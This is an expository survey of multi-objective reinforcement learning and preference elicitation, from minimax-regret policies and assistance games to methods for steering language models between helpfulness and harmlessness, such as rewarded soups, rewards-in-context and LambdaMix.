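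Some hard search problems also become tractable if a slightly worse policy is acceptable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) considers systems that must keep within limits, such as a maximum expected cost. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for most common types of limit. The paper proves that a near-optimal one can be found in polynomial time for three of these types, including limits on expected cost, a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. This difficulty doesn't arise for users whose utility is a weighted sum, because a deterministic policy is already best for them.

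### When the system knows only part of the preferences

After a few questions, a system may know only a range for the weights or rewards. If it has to deliver a policy at this point, it could choose the minimax-regret policy, which minimizes the largest possible loss. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* notes that finding such a policy is NP-hard for a Markov decision process with uncertain rewards. If the rewards were known exactly, this would be an ordinary single-objective problem, so partial knowledge of the user's preferences can leave the system with a harder problem than full knowledge would.

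*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes choosing a policy as a game against an adversary, who picks the most damaging rewards for that policy. As with uncertain weights, the worst loss always occurs at a corner of the set of possible rewards, but the set may have very many corners. If 20 separate rewards could each be anything from 0 to 1, there are 2²⁰ corners, more than a million.

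The safest policy may also be one that isn't best for any preference. Suppose the robot's owner has a weighted-sum utility with unknown weights, and the robot must choose how to drive on the ramp after earning (1, 1). Driving fast could lose 8 if the owner cares only about energy, and driving gently could lose 8 if the owner cares only about speed. Driving moderately can't lose more than 5, so it has the lowest max regret of the three. A single-objective solver would never suggest it, because no weights make it the best choice. Tossing a coin between fast and gentle would reduce the largest expected loss to 4.

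*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that it can be easy to find a policy that satisfies any one possible version of an environment but hard to find one that satisfies them all. In the proof, a policy makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and each version requires at least one of a few particular choices to be right. Satisfying every version is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The versions differ in their transitions (where actions lead), not in what the user wants, so the proof is only an analogy for uncertain preferences. The hardness results in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also concern uncertain transitions.

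Interactive methods avoid the problem by asking another question instead of searching for a safe compromise. On the ramp, Benabbou and Lust's corner method would find only the fast and gentle driving policies and ask the owner to compare them. The answer settles the choice, so the system doesn't need to consider moderate driving. If the owner doesn't answer, the system has only those two policies, and either could lose 8, even though a loss of at most 5 was possible.

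This works best with few objectives because there are then few corners. With two objectives, there are only two corners, however many states the problem has. Even the minimax-regret policy can then be computed efficiently if the system may choose at random. The system can solve the problem at each corner, then use a linear program to find the policy whose largest loss at any corner is smallest. NP-hardness is therefore a greater concern when a user is unsure about hundreds of separate rewards than when the user is unsure how to weigh speed against energy.

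When rewards are uncertain, interactive value iteration doesn't need to find a minimax-regret policy because it only compares two options at a time. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, computes the minimax-regret policy by going through the policies that are optimal for some possible reward function, which takes longer when there are more of them. If policies must be deterministic and stationary, an integer program can find the exact answer (*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, 2020), but this may take a long time on large problems.

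### The problem classes compared

| Problem class | What early preferences save | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process, weighted sum | All but one policy of the coverage set | Exploration and large state spaces, as in any single-objective problem |
| Spanning tree, weighted sum | A possibly exponential set of trees, replaced by one fast solve | Very little |
| Travelling salesman problem, weighted sum | All but one of the solves | The remaining solve, which is NP-hard |
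| Known concave utility of expected returns, stochastic policies | Computing the rest of the Pareto front | Choosing the actions for all states together |
| Known non-linear expected utility of returns | Preparing for other utility functions | Finding even one policy, because the best action depends on past rewards |
| Exact requirements for averages, deterministic policies without memory | Computing the rest of the Pareto front | Checking whether any policy meets the requirements, which is NP-complete with two objectives |
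| Partly known rewards, no further questions | Policies that the answers have ruled out | Finding the minimax-regret policy, which is NP-hard in general |
| Partly known weights, further questions possible | Solves at weights that the answers have ruled out | The number of corners when there are many objectives, and each solve if the underlying problem is hard |

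## When does preparing for many preferences pay, and when should the two be combined?

Training a policy for every preference takes a lot of work once, while asking for preferences during training takes less work but must be repeated for each new user. Which approach takes less work overall depends largely on how many users the system will serve, or how often their preferences will change.

### A break-even calculation

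The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that training a policy for one known preference costs 1 unit. Preparing for all preferences costs 5 units, and an interactive run costs 1.1, because the system does some extra training while it finds out what the user wants. With n users, preparing is cheaper when

5 < 1.1n

Interactive training takes 4.4 units for four users and 5.5 for five, so preparing in advance uses fewer units from the fifth user on. If preparation took 20 units, it would use fewer only from the nineteenth user on.

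The users' time also costs something. CBOB, for example, asks 40 questions in each run. If the run takes 80 minutes, that is one every two minutes, which leaves the user little time for anything else. If it takes a month, a question comes about every 17 hours, and the system has to wait for the answer or carry on without it. Suppose this inconvenience is worth 0.5 units, so that an interactive run costs 1.6. Users of a prepared system may have to answer questions too, but they can do so in one sitting, at a cost of perhaps 0.05. Preparation then pays when

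5 + 0.05n < 1.6n

which is from the fourth user.

A user whose preferences change can count as several users. With the original figures, if every change requires a new interactive run, preparing for many preferences is worthwhile from the fourth change. If the system can instead adapt its old policy for 0.4 units, preparing is worthwhile only from the tenth. These thresholds leave out the harm done while the system adapts, and apply only if the objectives stay the same.

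The calculation also assumes that each interactive run starts from nothing, but reusing earlier solutions often saves work. In the earlier example, the corner method needed four solves to find B for an owner with a weight of 0.6 on speed. Suppose the building's next owner has a weight of 0.2. The system already has the solutions for weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, so it can ask this owner to compare D with A and then D with B. The owner prefers D both times, and the system needs only one new solve, at 0.3, to confirm that nothing is better. After two owners, it has made the same five solves that optimistic linear support needed for the complete set. A designer who doesn't know how many users to expect can therefore start interactively, keep every result, and end up with a prepared set if enough users arrive.

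### Preparing first and asking afterwards

The user still has to choose a policy from a prepared set. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, argue that researchers have neglected this step, although a bad choice wastes the preparation. Their method asks the user questions to find their favourite policy in the finished set. Like CBOB, it models utility with a Gaussian process, but it shows the user only fully trained policies.

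The method assumes that more of any objective is better, and uses this assumption in two ways. It starts by guessing that the user's utility is an equally weighted sum of the objectives. It also adds comparisons that the user never sees, in which each option beats an imaginary one with the worst score on every objective and loses to another with the best scores. In tests with simulated users and five objectives, the initial guess helped at first, but keeping it eventually made the results worse than having no guess. The version that worked best dropped the guess after five questions and kept the hidden comparisons throughout.

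Zintgraf and colleagues also compared several kinds of question. In pairwise questions, the user compares the current favourite with one new option, while in ranking, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list. Suppose an owner with a weight of 0.6 on speed sees B, A, C and D in that order. With pairwise questions, the owner picks B three times, which gives the system no information about the order of the other three. The ranked list also shows that the owner prefers A to C and C to D. With simulated users, ranking led to better choices in fewer rounds than pairwise questions, especially when the answers were noisy.

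This advantage disappeared with real people. The researchers collected 50 responses from online workers, who looked for the best of 50 job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. In one minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and reached similar utility with all three types. Ranking was the most popular, although slightly more people found it too much effort. The participants were following a written description of somebody else's preferences, so the study can't show how well people work out their own.

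A trial with the city of Amsterdam used real preferences. Engineers simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic under 256 settings of the traffic controls, ten times each, and scored the results on 11 objectives, such as queues and delays in different directions. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Two of the city's traffic experts then searched for the best one, using both kinds of question:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
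|---|---|---|
| Order | Pairwise, then ranking | Ranking, then pairwise |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time for pairwise questions (min:s) | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Time for ranking questions (min:s) | 1:43 | 6:14 |

Both people preferred ranking options to comparing pairs. They chose the same setting when ranking and different settings when comparing pairs, but with only two people this could be a coincidence. Each was faster with whichever kind of question came second, so the times reflect practice more than the kind of question.

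Asking afterwards removes the wait between questions and the risk of judging half-trained policies. The experts finished in minutes because 2,560 simulations had already been run. But asking afterwards does not reduce the preparation needed, and the experts could choose only from settings that somebody had thought to simulate.

### Preparing when nobody knows the rewards

In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy use the same order for Markov decision processes whose numerical rewards are unknown. They first compute a set of policies that can serve any user, then question each user, whereas interactive value iteration would question the user during the calculation. In their example, a person can swim, cycle, read or visit an exhibition, and the designer knows only whether each activity is sporty or artistic. A policy's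 value vector contains the expected amounts of sport and art, and the unknown rewards for sport and art are the weights on those amounts.

To build the set, the algorithm takes a stored policy and works out how its value vector would change if it took a different action in one state. In a building with 1,000 states and four actions, there are up to 4,000 such changes. The algorithm groups changes that push the value vector in similar directions and makes each group's changes together, which gives a few new policies instead of thousands. It then discards policies whose value vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape containing them all) or within ε of one it already has. If the final set has a vector within ε of every useful one, a user whose weights sum to one loses at most ε by choosing from it.

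The second algorithm finds the user's favourite policy by comparing policies in pairs. Like the improved version of interactive value iteration, it queries the user only when what is known about the weights doesn't determine which policy is better, and it picks the question that divides the remaining possible weights most evenly. Each new user answers their own questions but starts from the same set of policies, so the computation needed to build the set is spread over all users.

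### Preparing for a plausible range

Both algorithms also accept limits on the weights from the start, so a designer who can rule out some preferences can avoid preparing for them. Suppose there are three objectives and nobody would give any of them a weight below 0.2. The remaining weights form a triangle with sides 0.4 times as long as those of the triangle of all possible weights, and 16% of its area. With six objectives and a minimum weight of 0.1, only about 1% (0.4⁵) of the original volume remains.

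The saving in training is usually smaller than this. For the delivery robot, limiting the weight on speed to between 0.2 and 0.8 removes 40% of the range, but owners in the remaining range still need A, B and D. Limiting it to between 0.4 and 0.7 leaves only B. With a preference-conditioned policy, the designer would draw training weights only from the chosen range, and could use the same amount of training on fewer trade-offs.

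Preparing for a narrow range is risky because the range may be wrong. If the robot has only B, an owner with a weight of 0.9 on speed loses 1.2 and an owner with a weight of 0.1 loses 2. Suppose that preparing for the narrow range takes 2 units instead of 5, and that one user in ten falls outside it and needs a separate run that takes 1.1. These runs add an average of 0.11 per user, so the narrow range takes less in total than full preparation for up to 27 users. This assumes that the system notices when a user is outside the range, but a user who sees only minor variations on B may never find out that a much faster robot was possible.

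Narrowing the range of preferences therefore avoids training for unlikely ones but still requires training for the rest. A rough search over the whole range, like CBOB's seeding stage, can help decide where to narrow it.

### Learning the objectives from comparisons

Comfort is much harder to put into a reward function than speed. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) describes a method that learns reward functions from comparisons, whereas MORAL uses demonstrations. The method doesn't fix the trade-off between objectives.

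The method alternates between practice and questions:

1. The system picks pairs of short segments of its own behaviour, and several random weight vectors.
2. For each pair and each weight vector, a teacher indicates which segment is better for a user with those weights, or that they are equally good.
3. The system adjusts its estimated reward vector for each step, r̂, so that the totals of w·r̂ predict these answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, as MORAL does.
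4. It recalculates the rewards of all the steps it has stored, and continues to train a preference-conditioned policy with envelope Q-learning.

A person might find it strange to be asked which of two drives is better for somebody who cares 30% about safety and 70% about comfort. If all the weight is on safety, the question is just which drive was safer. Mu and colleagues prove that these simpler questions are enough, in principle, to identify the whole Pareto front. If we know which policy is better on each objective, we can tell whether one dominates the other, so this works even for policies like C that no weighted sum would select.

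They also prove that if the learned rewards agree with all the teacher's answers, the best policy under those rewards is the best one for the teacher. They further prove that any policy the teacher considers best for some weights is on the Pareto front. The second result requires all weights to be positive, because an owner who gives energy no weight is indifferent between (10, 1) and (10, 0), even though (10, 1) dominates (10, 0).

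The proofs assume a perfect teacher and long segments. A short segment may look good because its costs come later. To rule this out, the difference between two segments of H steps has to be at least

2γᴴr_max/(1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest possible weighted reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, no two segments can differ by this much unless they are at least 69 steps long. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps. That is enough for the fruit tree, where a whole run takes six steps, but elsewhere the experiments go beyond what the theorem covers.

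Mu and colleagues compared their method, which learns from comparisons, with envelope Q-learning that received the true rewards. On three standard benchmarks, average utility was similar, though hypervolume was lower on one of them. On two more realistic tasks, controlling an energy store and driving on a three-lane highway, their method achieved higher average utility. This is surprising because the teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards, so the answers couldn't have added any information. The learned rewards may be easier to learn from. Mu and colleagues suggest that on the highway, the true rewards led the system to focus on speed too early. Each method had only five runs.

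An energy company could use the finished policy to put more weight on cost when electricity is expensive, and more on equipment life when the equipment is under strain. The experiments measure the policy's average performance over many weights, but not how it performs when the weights change during operation.

The method removes the need to write reward functions, but it still requires training for every weight vector and adds many questions. Each round used 300 pairs for each of ten weight vectors, or 3,000 answers. A person working at the pace of the online workers who compared job offers would need more than three hours per round.

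### Letting the user decline to choose

A person who watches a fast, rough drive and a slow, smooth one may be unable to say which is better. Many systems discard such answers. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat them as evidence that the objectives conflict. The user sees two runs, without any weights, and can prefer either one, call them equal, or call them incomparable.

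Their model starts from the difference between the two value vectors, δ, and gives each of the four answers a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (sum of δ)/2 |
| Second is better | −(sum of δ)/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | g√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β |

Here d is the number of objectives, and α, β and g describe how readily the user gives the last two answers. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. With g = α = 0.5 and β = 0, comparing the robot's A with its D gives a difference of (9, −9). The sum is zero and the spread is large, so the model predicts "incomparable" with 99% probability. Comparing B with a policy worth (5, 4) gives a difference of (3, 3), and the model predicts with 88% probability that the user prefers B.

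Drago and colleagues prove that letting people answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. With one objective, the usual loss is convex in the difference in utility, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck. With two or more, no sensible model gives a convex loss, because "incomparable" should be likely when the difference is (9, −9) or (−9, 9), but unlikely halfway between them, where the two runs are equally good. If training finds the best fit, the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If training gets stuck, the bound has an additional term that depends on how often people answer "incomparable" and that more data doesn't remove. For two objectives, the paper gives an efficient procedure that avoids getting stuck.

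The system also learns less about the objectives from the answers as the number of objectives grows. With two, it can recover them except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three, many different sets of objectives explain the answers equally well. For example, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) between two runs have the same sum and standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers for both. Yet the objectives conflict only in the second case. In the first, one run is at least as good as the other on all three.

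With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also Pareto optimal under the true rewards, though these policies may not cover the whole Pareto front. With three, this holds for weights close to equal, and the guarantee weakens as the weights become more unequal. With more than three, Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees as vacuous. The paper is theoretical, with one example in a small grid world.

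Unlike the method of Mu and colleagues, this doesn't require imagining a user with particular weights. It still requires training for every trade-off and knowing how many objectives there are.

### Inferring the goal while acting

A system can also train for many possible goals in advance and then work out the user's goal while helping. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. The assistant has to infer it from the person's ordinary actions, so it needs no separate questionnaire.

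Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AssistanceZero*, where an assistant helps a person build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. The world has 1,100 locations, each of which can be empty or contain one of nine kinds of block. Only the person knows the plan of the house. Each block either of them places or removes earns 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it doesn't. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

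Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that CBOB uses, easily learned to build a house from a known plan, but it was little use as an assistant on the same task when the plan was unknown. Without the plan, most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves and choosing those that turned out well. To simulate its own situation, the assistant has to predict what the person will do next and which blocks will earn a reward, so its network learns to predict both. It predicts the block at each location separately, so it doesn't have to list the possible houses. If it gives a block a 70% chance of being right, placing that block earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40%, the average is −0.2,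 so the assistant does better to wait until the person has revealed more of the plan.

Training needs a simulated person, and the choice of simulation matters. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people. Models that maximised the reward built much faster than real people, and models that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. The researchers therefore combined imitation with planning, and the resulting model finished 91% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people.

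They tested the assistant with this model on 1,000 houses that it hadn't seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a separate test with a simpler simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best version of proximal policy optimisation built 7%. Turning off the simulated look-ahead after training made no difference, so the advantage came from better training rather than from extra computation during use.

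Real people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

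An expert helped in only half of the 18 sessions, so the imitating assistant had few demonstrations to learn from, and more data might have narrowed the gap. None of the assistants could ask questions, so the study can't show whether watching the user works better than asking a few well-chosen questions. Participants also had a definite house to build, while many users of a real assistant would still be deciding what they wanted.

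This approach avoids separate questions and retraining for each user, so it is attractive when many people each need help with a short task. It still requires training for a wide range of goals, and it also requires building a realistic model of how people behave. Users have to correct any wrong guesses.

### When the preference changes every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the user may want something different in every round, unlike a house plan that stays fixed during building. The user acts, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference behind it. The two start with no common language, so they have to learn what each action should signal, while the actions also earn rewards.

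The number of possible combinations of user and assistant strategies grows very quickly. With ten preferences and four actions for each player, the user has 4¹⁰ ways to choose actions and the assistant has 4⁴ ways to respond, which makes about 268 million combinations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players whose reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best combination. The total shortfall from this level grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on how to read sequences of actions, it takes only four times as many. The guarantee holds for any sequence of preferences that doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

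No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63% unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. The difficulty arises when the user has fewer signals than possible preferences. Suppose the user's actions serve only as signals and there are four of them, but the user may have any of 100 preferences. The players must then choose four responses that include a good one for as many preferences as possible. A designer who can provide only four policies for 100 users has the same problem. If the user has a separate signal for each preference, the assistant can learn the best response to each one separately, which removes this difficulty.

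## How does the choice arise in training language models?

A company that trains a chatbot for millions of people can't question each of them during training. Annotators usually answer the questions instead, comparing pairs of responses so that the system can learn what counts as helpful or harmless. The delivery robot's owner both answered the questions and used the robot, but a chatbot's annotators and users are normally different people. A user may want a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and more answers from the annotators may reveal nothing about what that user wants.

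### Learned objectives and a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from a model that can already write sensible responses. Developers fit a reward model to the annotators' comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is a network that gives a score r(x, y) to response y to prompt x. Developers may fit one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the two scores form a reward vector. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher.

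For a user with weights w, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[w·r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))]

Here π₀ is the starting model. The second term is a penalty, and its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes that the weights are known before training, which makes this a single-objective problem. The best policy then has a simple form:

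π_w(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(w·r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a full answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal with the scores reversed. The starting model gives each half the time, and β = 1. The best policy gives the full answer 60% of the time with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, and 88% of the time with a weight of 1. Without the penalty, the best policy would switch from always refusing to always answering as the weight passed 0.5.

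The penalty therefore smooths out the jumps that made the robot's problem awkward, such as the one from B to A at a weight of 0.75. In principle every weight vector now has its own best policy, but similar weights need similar policies. There is also a shortcut. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for each objective alone, with the same β, then

π_w(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ × π₂(y | x)^w₂

Two specialist models are enough to reconstruct the best policy for every weighting, but the formula for doing so is exact only for perfectly trained specialists and complete responses. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, so combining the specialists' predictions at each step is an approximation, and it requires running both models.

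Starting from a sensible model also makes a chatbot's responses worth comparing from the beginning, whereas CBOB had to train for a while before its first question because comparisons of clumsy policies were misleading. However, the penalty discourages large changes, so training mostly searches among responses the model might have given anyway. A response that the starting model gives once in a million times needs a reward advantage of about 14β to become as likely as one it almost always gives.

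### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, combine specialists without running them all. They train one copy of the starting model for each reward, and then average the copies' parameters:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

Here θᵢ is the list of parameters of the specialist for reward i, and the coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to one. With N rewards, the method takes N training runs, however many users there are.

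Averaging the specialists' parameters might not work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, a network might have a single parameter θ and two rewards, −θ² and −(θ − 1)². The specialists, each trained on one reward, have θ = 0 and θ = 1, and each scores 0 on its own reward and −1 on the other. Their average, θ = 0.5, scores −0.25 on both, which is better than −0.5, the midpoint of the specialists' scores. For a user with weights (w₁, w₂) that sum to 1, the best parameter is w₂, which is the average of the specialists' parameters weighted by w. But if the rewards dipped sharply between 0 and 1, the average could be worse than either specialist.

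Rame and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that an averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the same average of the specialists' scores. They also hypothesize that the averaged models together make up the Pareto front of what this kind of training can achieve. Both hypotheses depend on all the specialists starting from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. The theoretical support covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards, so the evidence is mainly experimental.

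In the main experiments with text, they trained LLaMA-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, to write summaries. They compared the averaged models with models trained separately on different mixtures of two rewards. They report hypervolume as the area between each trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower figures are better here:

| Task | Averages of two specialists | Separate run for each weighting |
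|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The curves are close, even though the averages needed only two training runs. On image captions, the user's weights were also nearly the best averaging coefficients. Combining the specialists' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but doubled the computation for each caption.

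Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) later found in *Rewards-in-Context* that averaged models consistently did worse than separately trained ones on an assistant task. Averaging may therefore give up some quality in exchange for fewer training runs.

### Putting the preferences in the prompt

Yang and Pan's group (not the one behind envelope Q-learning) proposed training a single model that reads the desired scores in its prompt. Their method has three stages:

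1. Score every response in an existing dataset with the reward models, add the scores to the prompts, and train the language model to reproduce each response from its prompt and scores.
2. Ask the model for combinations of scores near the Pareto front, score its new responses, and train it further on those in the top 30% for at least one reward. This stage also reuses responses from the original dataset that pass the same test.
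3. When a user supplies weights, convert them into scores to request.

The simplest conversion would request scores in proportion to the weights. Suppose both scores run from −2 to 2 and the user's weights are (0.7, 0.3). A proportional conversion requests 0.8 and −0.8, which is needlessly modest if the model can do better on both. For N objectives, the researchers instead request the maximum for any objective whose weight is at least 1/N, and otherwise

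minimum + N × wᵢ × (maximum − minimum)

This requests 2 and 0.4 for the same user, and it gave better trade-off curves in their tests.

The labels resemble the hindsight relabelling that Bonin and colleagues found harmful for simulated robots, but they describe both the trade-off in each response and how good the response was. The model can therefore learn from a poor response without treating it as a good one.

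In experiments with Llama-2 7B, the method's trade-off curves lay outside those of both averaging and separate training. It also used much less computing time:

| Method | Training runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reinforcement learning for five weightings | 5 | 1,477 |
| Averages of two specialists | 2 | 623 |
| Rewards-in-context, stage 1 only | 1 | 54 |
| Rewards-in-context, with two rounds of stage 2 | 1 | 153 |

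Most of this saving comes from training one model instead of five. Each reinforcement learning run took about 295 hours, so avoiding four of them saves about 1,180 hours. Training the remaining model to imitate labelled responses, instead of using reinforcement learning, saves roughly another 140 hours. So even a developer who knew the user's weights exactly, and needed only one reinforcement learning run, would have spent less time on rewards-in-context.

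However, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that prompts may give limited control and that results can depend on how the prompt expresses the preference weights. Other methods, such as Wang and colleagues' conditional language policies (2024), can use these weights to change the model's parameters directly. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues also criticise existing methods for needing too much compute to train or steering the model too little.

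### Training the mixtures together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, keep the idea of mixing parameters but train the parts together. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the base model unchanged and adds a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. In each layer where the method adds adapters, the parameters are

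W(w) = W₀ + c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

where W₀ comes from the base model, D₁ and D₂ come from the adapters, and c is a constant. During training, the system picks a weight vector, mixes the adapters accordingly, and generates several responses to the same prompt. It standardises each reward within this group, so that a reward with a wide numerical range doesn't dominate, and combines the results using the same weights. Responses with above-average totals become more likely. Training begins with equal weights and gradually widens the range.

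A rewarded soup never tests its mixtures during training. LambdaMix trains every mixture it samples on the responses that this mixture produces. Karouzos and Aletras checked whether this matters by fixing parts of the procedure at equal weights. With Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, the results for helpfulness and harmlessness were:

| Training method | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
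|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the adapter mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither varies | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The ranges show how much the average scores changed as the researchers moved the weights from one extreme to the other. The control is useful to users only when both parts vary together.

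The hypervolume results are less clear. The version that never varied its weights still scored higher than prompting, the strongest competing method on this measure. About half of LambdaMix's lead over prompting therefore seems to come from other features, such as its two adapters, and not from training for many preferences. These features might also explain why LambdaMix at equal weights beat models trained specifically for equal weights, scoring 5.59 and 8.49 against 5.04 and 7.75 for the best of them.

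LambdaMix generated 32,000 responses in one training run, while training a separate specialist for each of five weightings took 160,000. Merging two specialists took 64,000. For a company with many users, preparing in advance would therefore take fewer responses than training a specialist for each preference, even if those users had only a few different preferences.

Helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from learned reward models, so a high score could reflect a flaw in the reward model. A task that combined maths problems with instructions about format and wording avoids this, because a program can check the answers. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 steadily increased the share of correct, properly marked answers from 47% to 95% and reduced compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between separately trained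 adapters had a higher hypervolume on both tasks. All the experiments used only two objectives.

The weights control average scores, and the score of a single response can move the other way. For a question about manipulative marketing, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.5 lowered the harmlessness score from 10.6 to 5.8, but raising the weight to 1 brought the score back up to 7.8. Karouzos and Aletras also warn that users could turn harmlessness down to get dangerous responses, and recommend restricting the available settings where necessary. A developer may therefore have good reason not to serve every preference.

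### Why a reward model goes out of date

All these methods depend on the reward models, which are reliable only for responses similar to those the annotators compared. Suppose the annotators saw summaries of one to three sentences and usually preferred longer ones. The reward model might learn that every extra sentence adds a point to the score. Even if readers like four sentences best, reinforcement learning could then push the language model towards writing ten-sentence summaries, which get the highest predicted score but annoy readers.

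Random errors in the reward model also cause problems, because training favors responses that are scored too high. If 100 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring response scores about 2.5 points too high on average. The more thoroughly training optimizes for high scores, the more of these errors it exploits.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains that developers add the KL penalty partly to prevent this. The penalty limits how far the model can drift, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and neither does knowing the user's weights. If all the weight is on helpfulness, the reward comes entirely from the helpfulness model, and training pushes responses as far as possible towards higher scores from it. A system prepared for every weighting needs each reward model to be accurate for the responses it scores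 highest, even though there may be few comparisons of such responses.

The obvious remedy is to ask annotators about the current model's responses during training and update the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a schedule for this. By episode n out of N, the system should have collected

l₀ + (L − l₀)(1 − (1 − n/N)²)

answers, where l₀ is the number before training and L the final total. Halfway through, it has 75% of the additional answers. If the annotators fall behind, training pauses until they catch up. The system retrains the reward model 19 times along the way.

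This human feedback during training mattered for summarisation but not for simpler tasks that only changed the style of the text. This may be because a reward model can learn a simple style from early examples, while the language model produces new kinds of bad summaries as it changes. The result fits Christiano and colleagues' 2017 finding that asking all the questions at the start worked badly in Pong.

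### Fresh responses without fresh answers

Researchers call training "online" when it uses new data from the current model, and "offline" when it uses only a fixed dataset. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the terms have no agreed definition. The main disagreement is about whether training against a fixed reward model counts as online. It helps to separate the source of the responses from the source of the judgements:

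| Arrangement | Responses | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | Existing dataset | Earlier human answers |
| Fresh responses with a fixed judge | Current model | Model fitted to earlier human answers |
| Fresh responses with fresh answers | Current model | People, during training |

Only the bottom row involves asking anyone during training. The 2019 experiment compared the bottom and middle rows, but much of the later debate has been about the top two.

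*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches directly. Both versions used the same loss function to learn to prefer the better of two responses. The offline version took its pairs from a fixed dataset. The online version generated new pairs and ranked them with a preference model fitted to that dataset, so it added no new human information.

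The researchers tested summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and used a separate preference model to judge quality. In both versions, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same KL divergence, the online version was generally better, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one fixed set for the online version.

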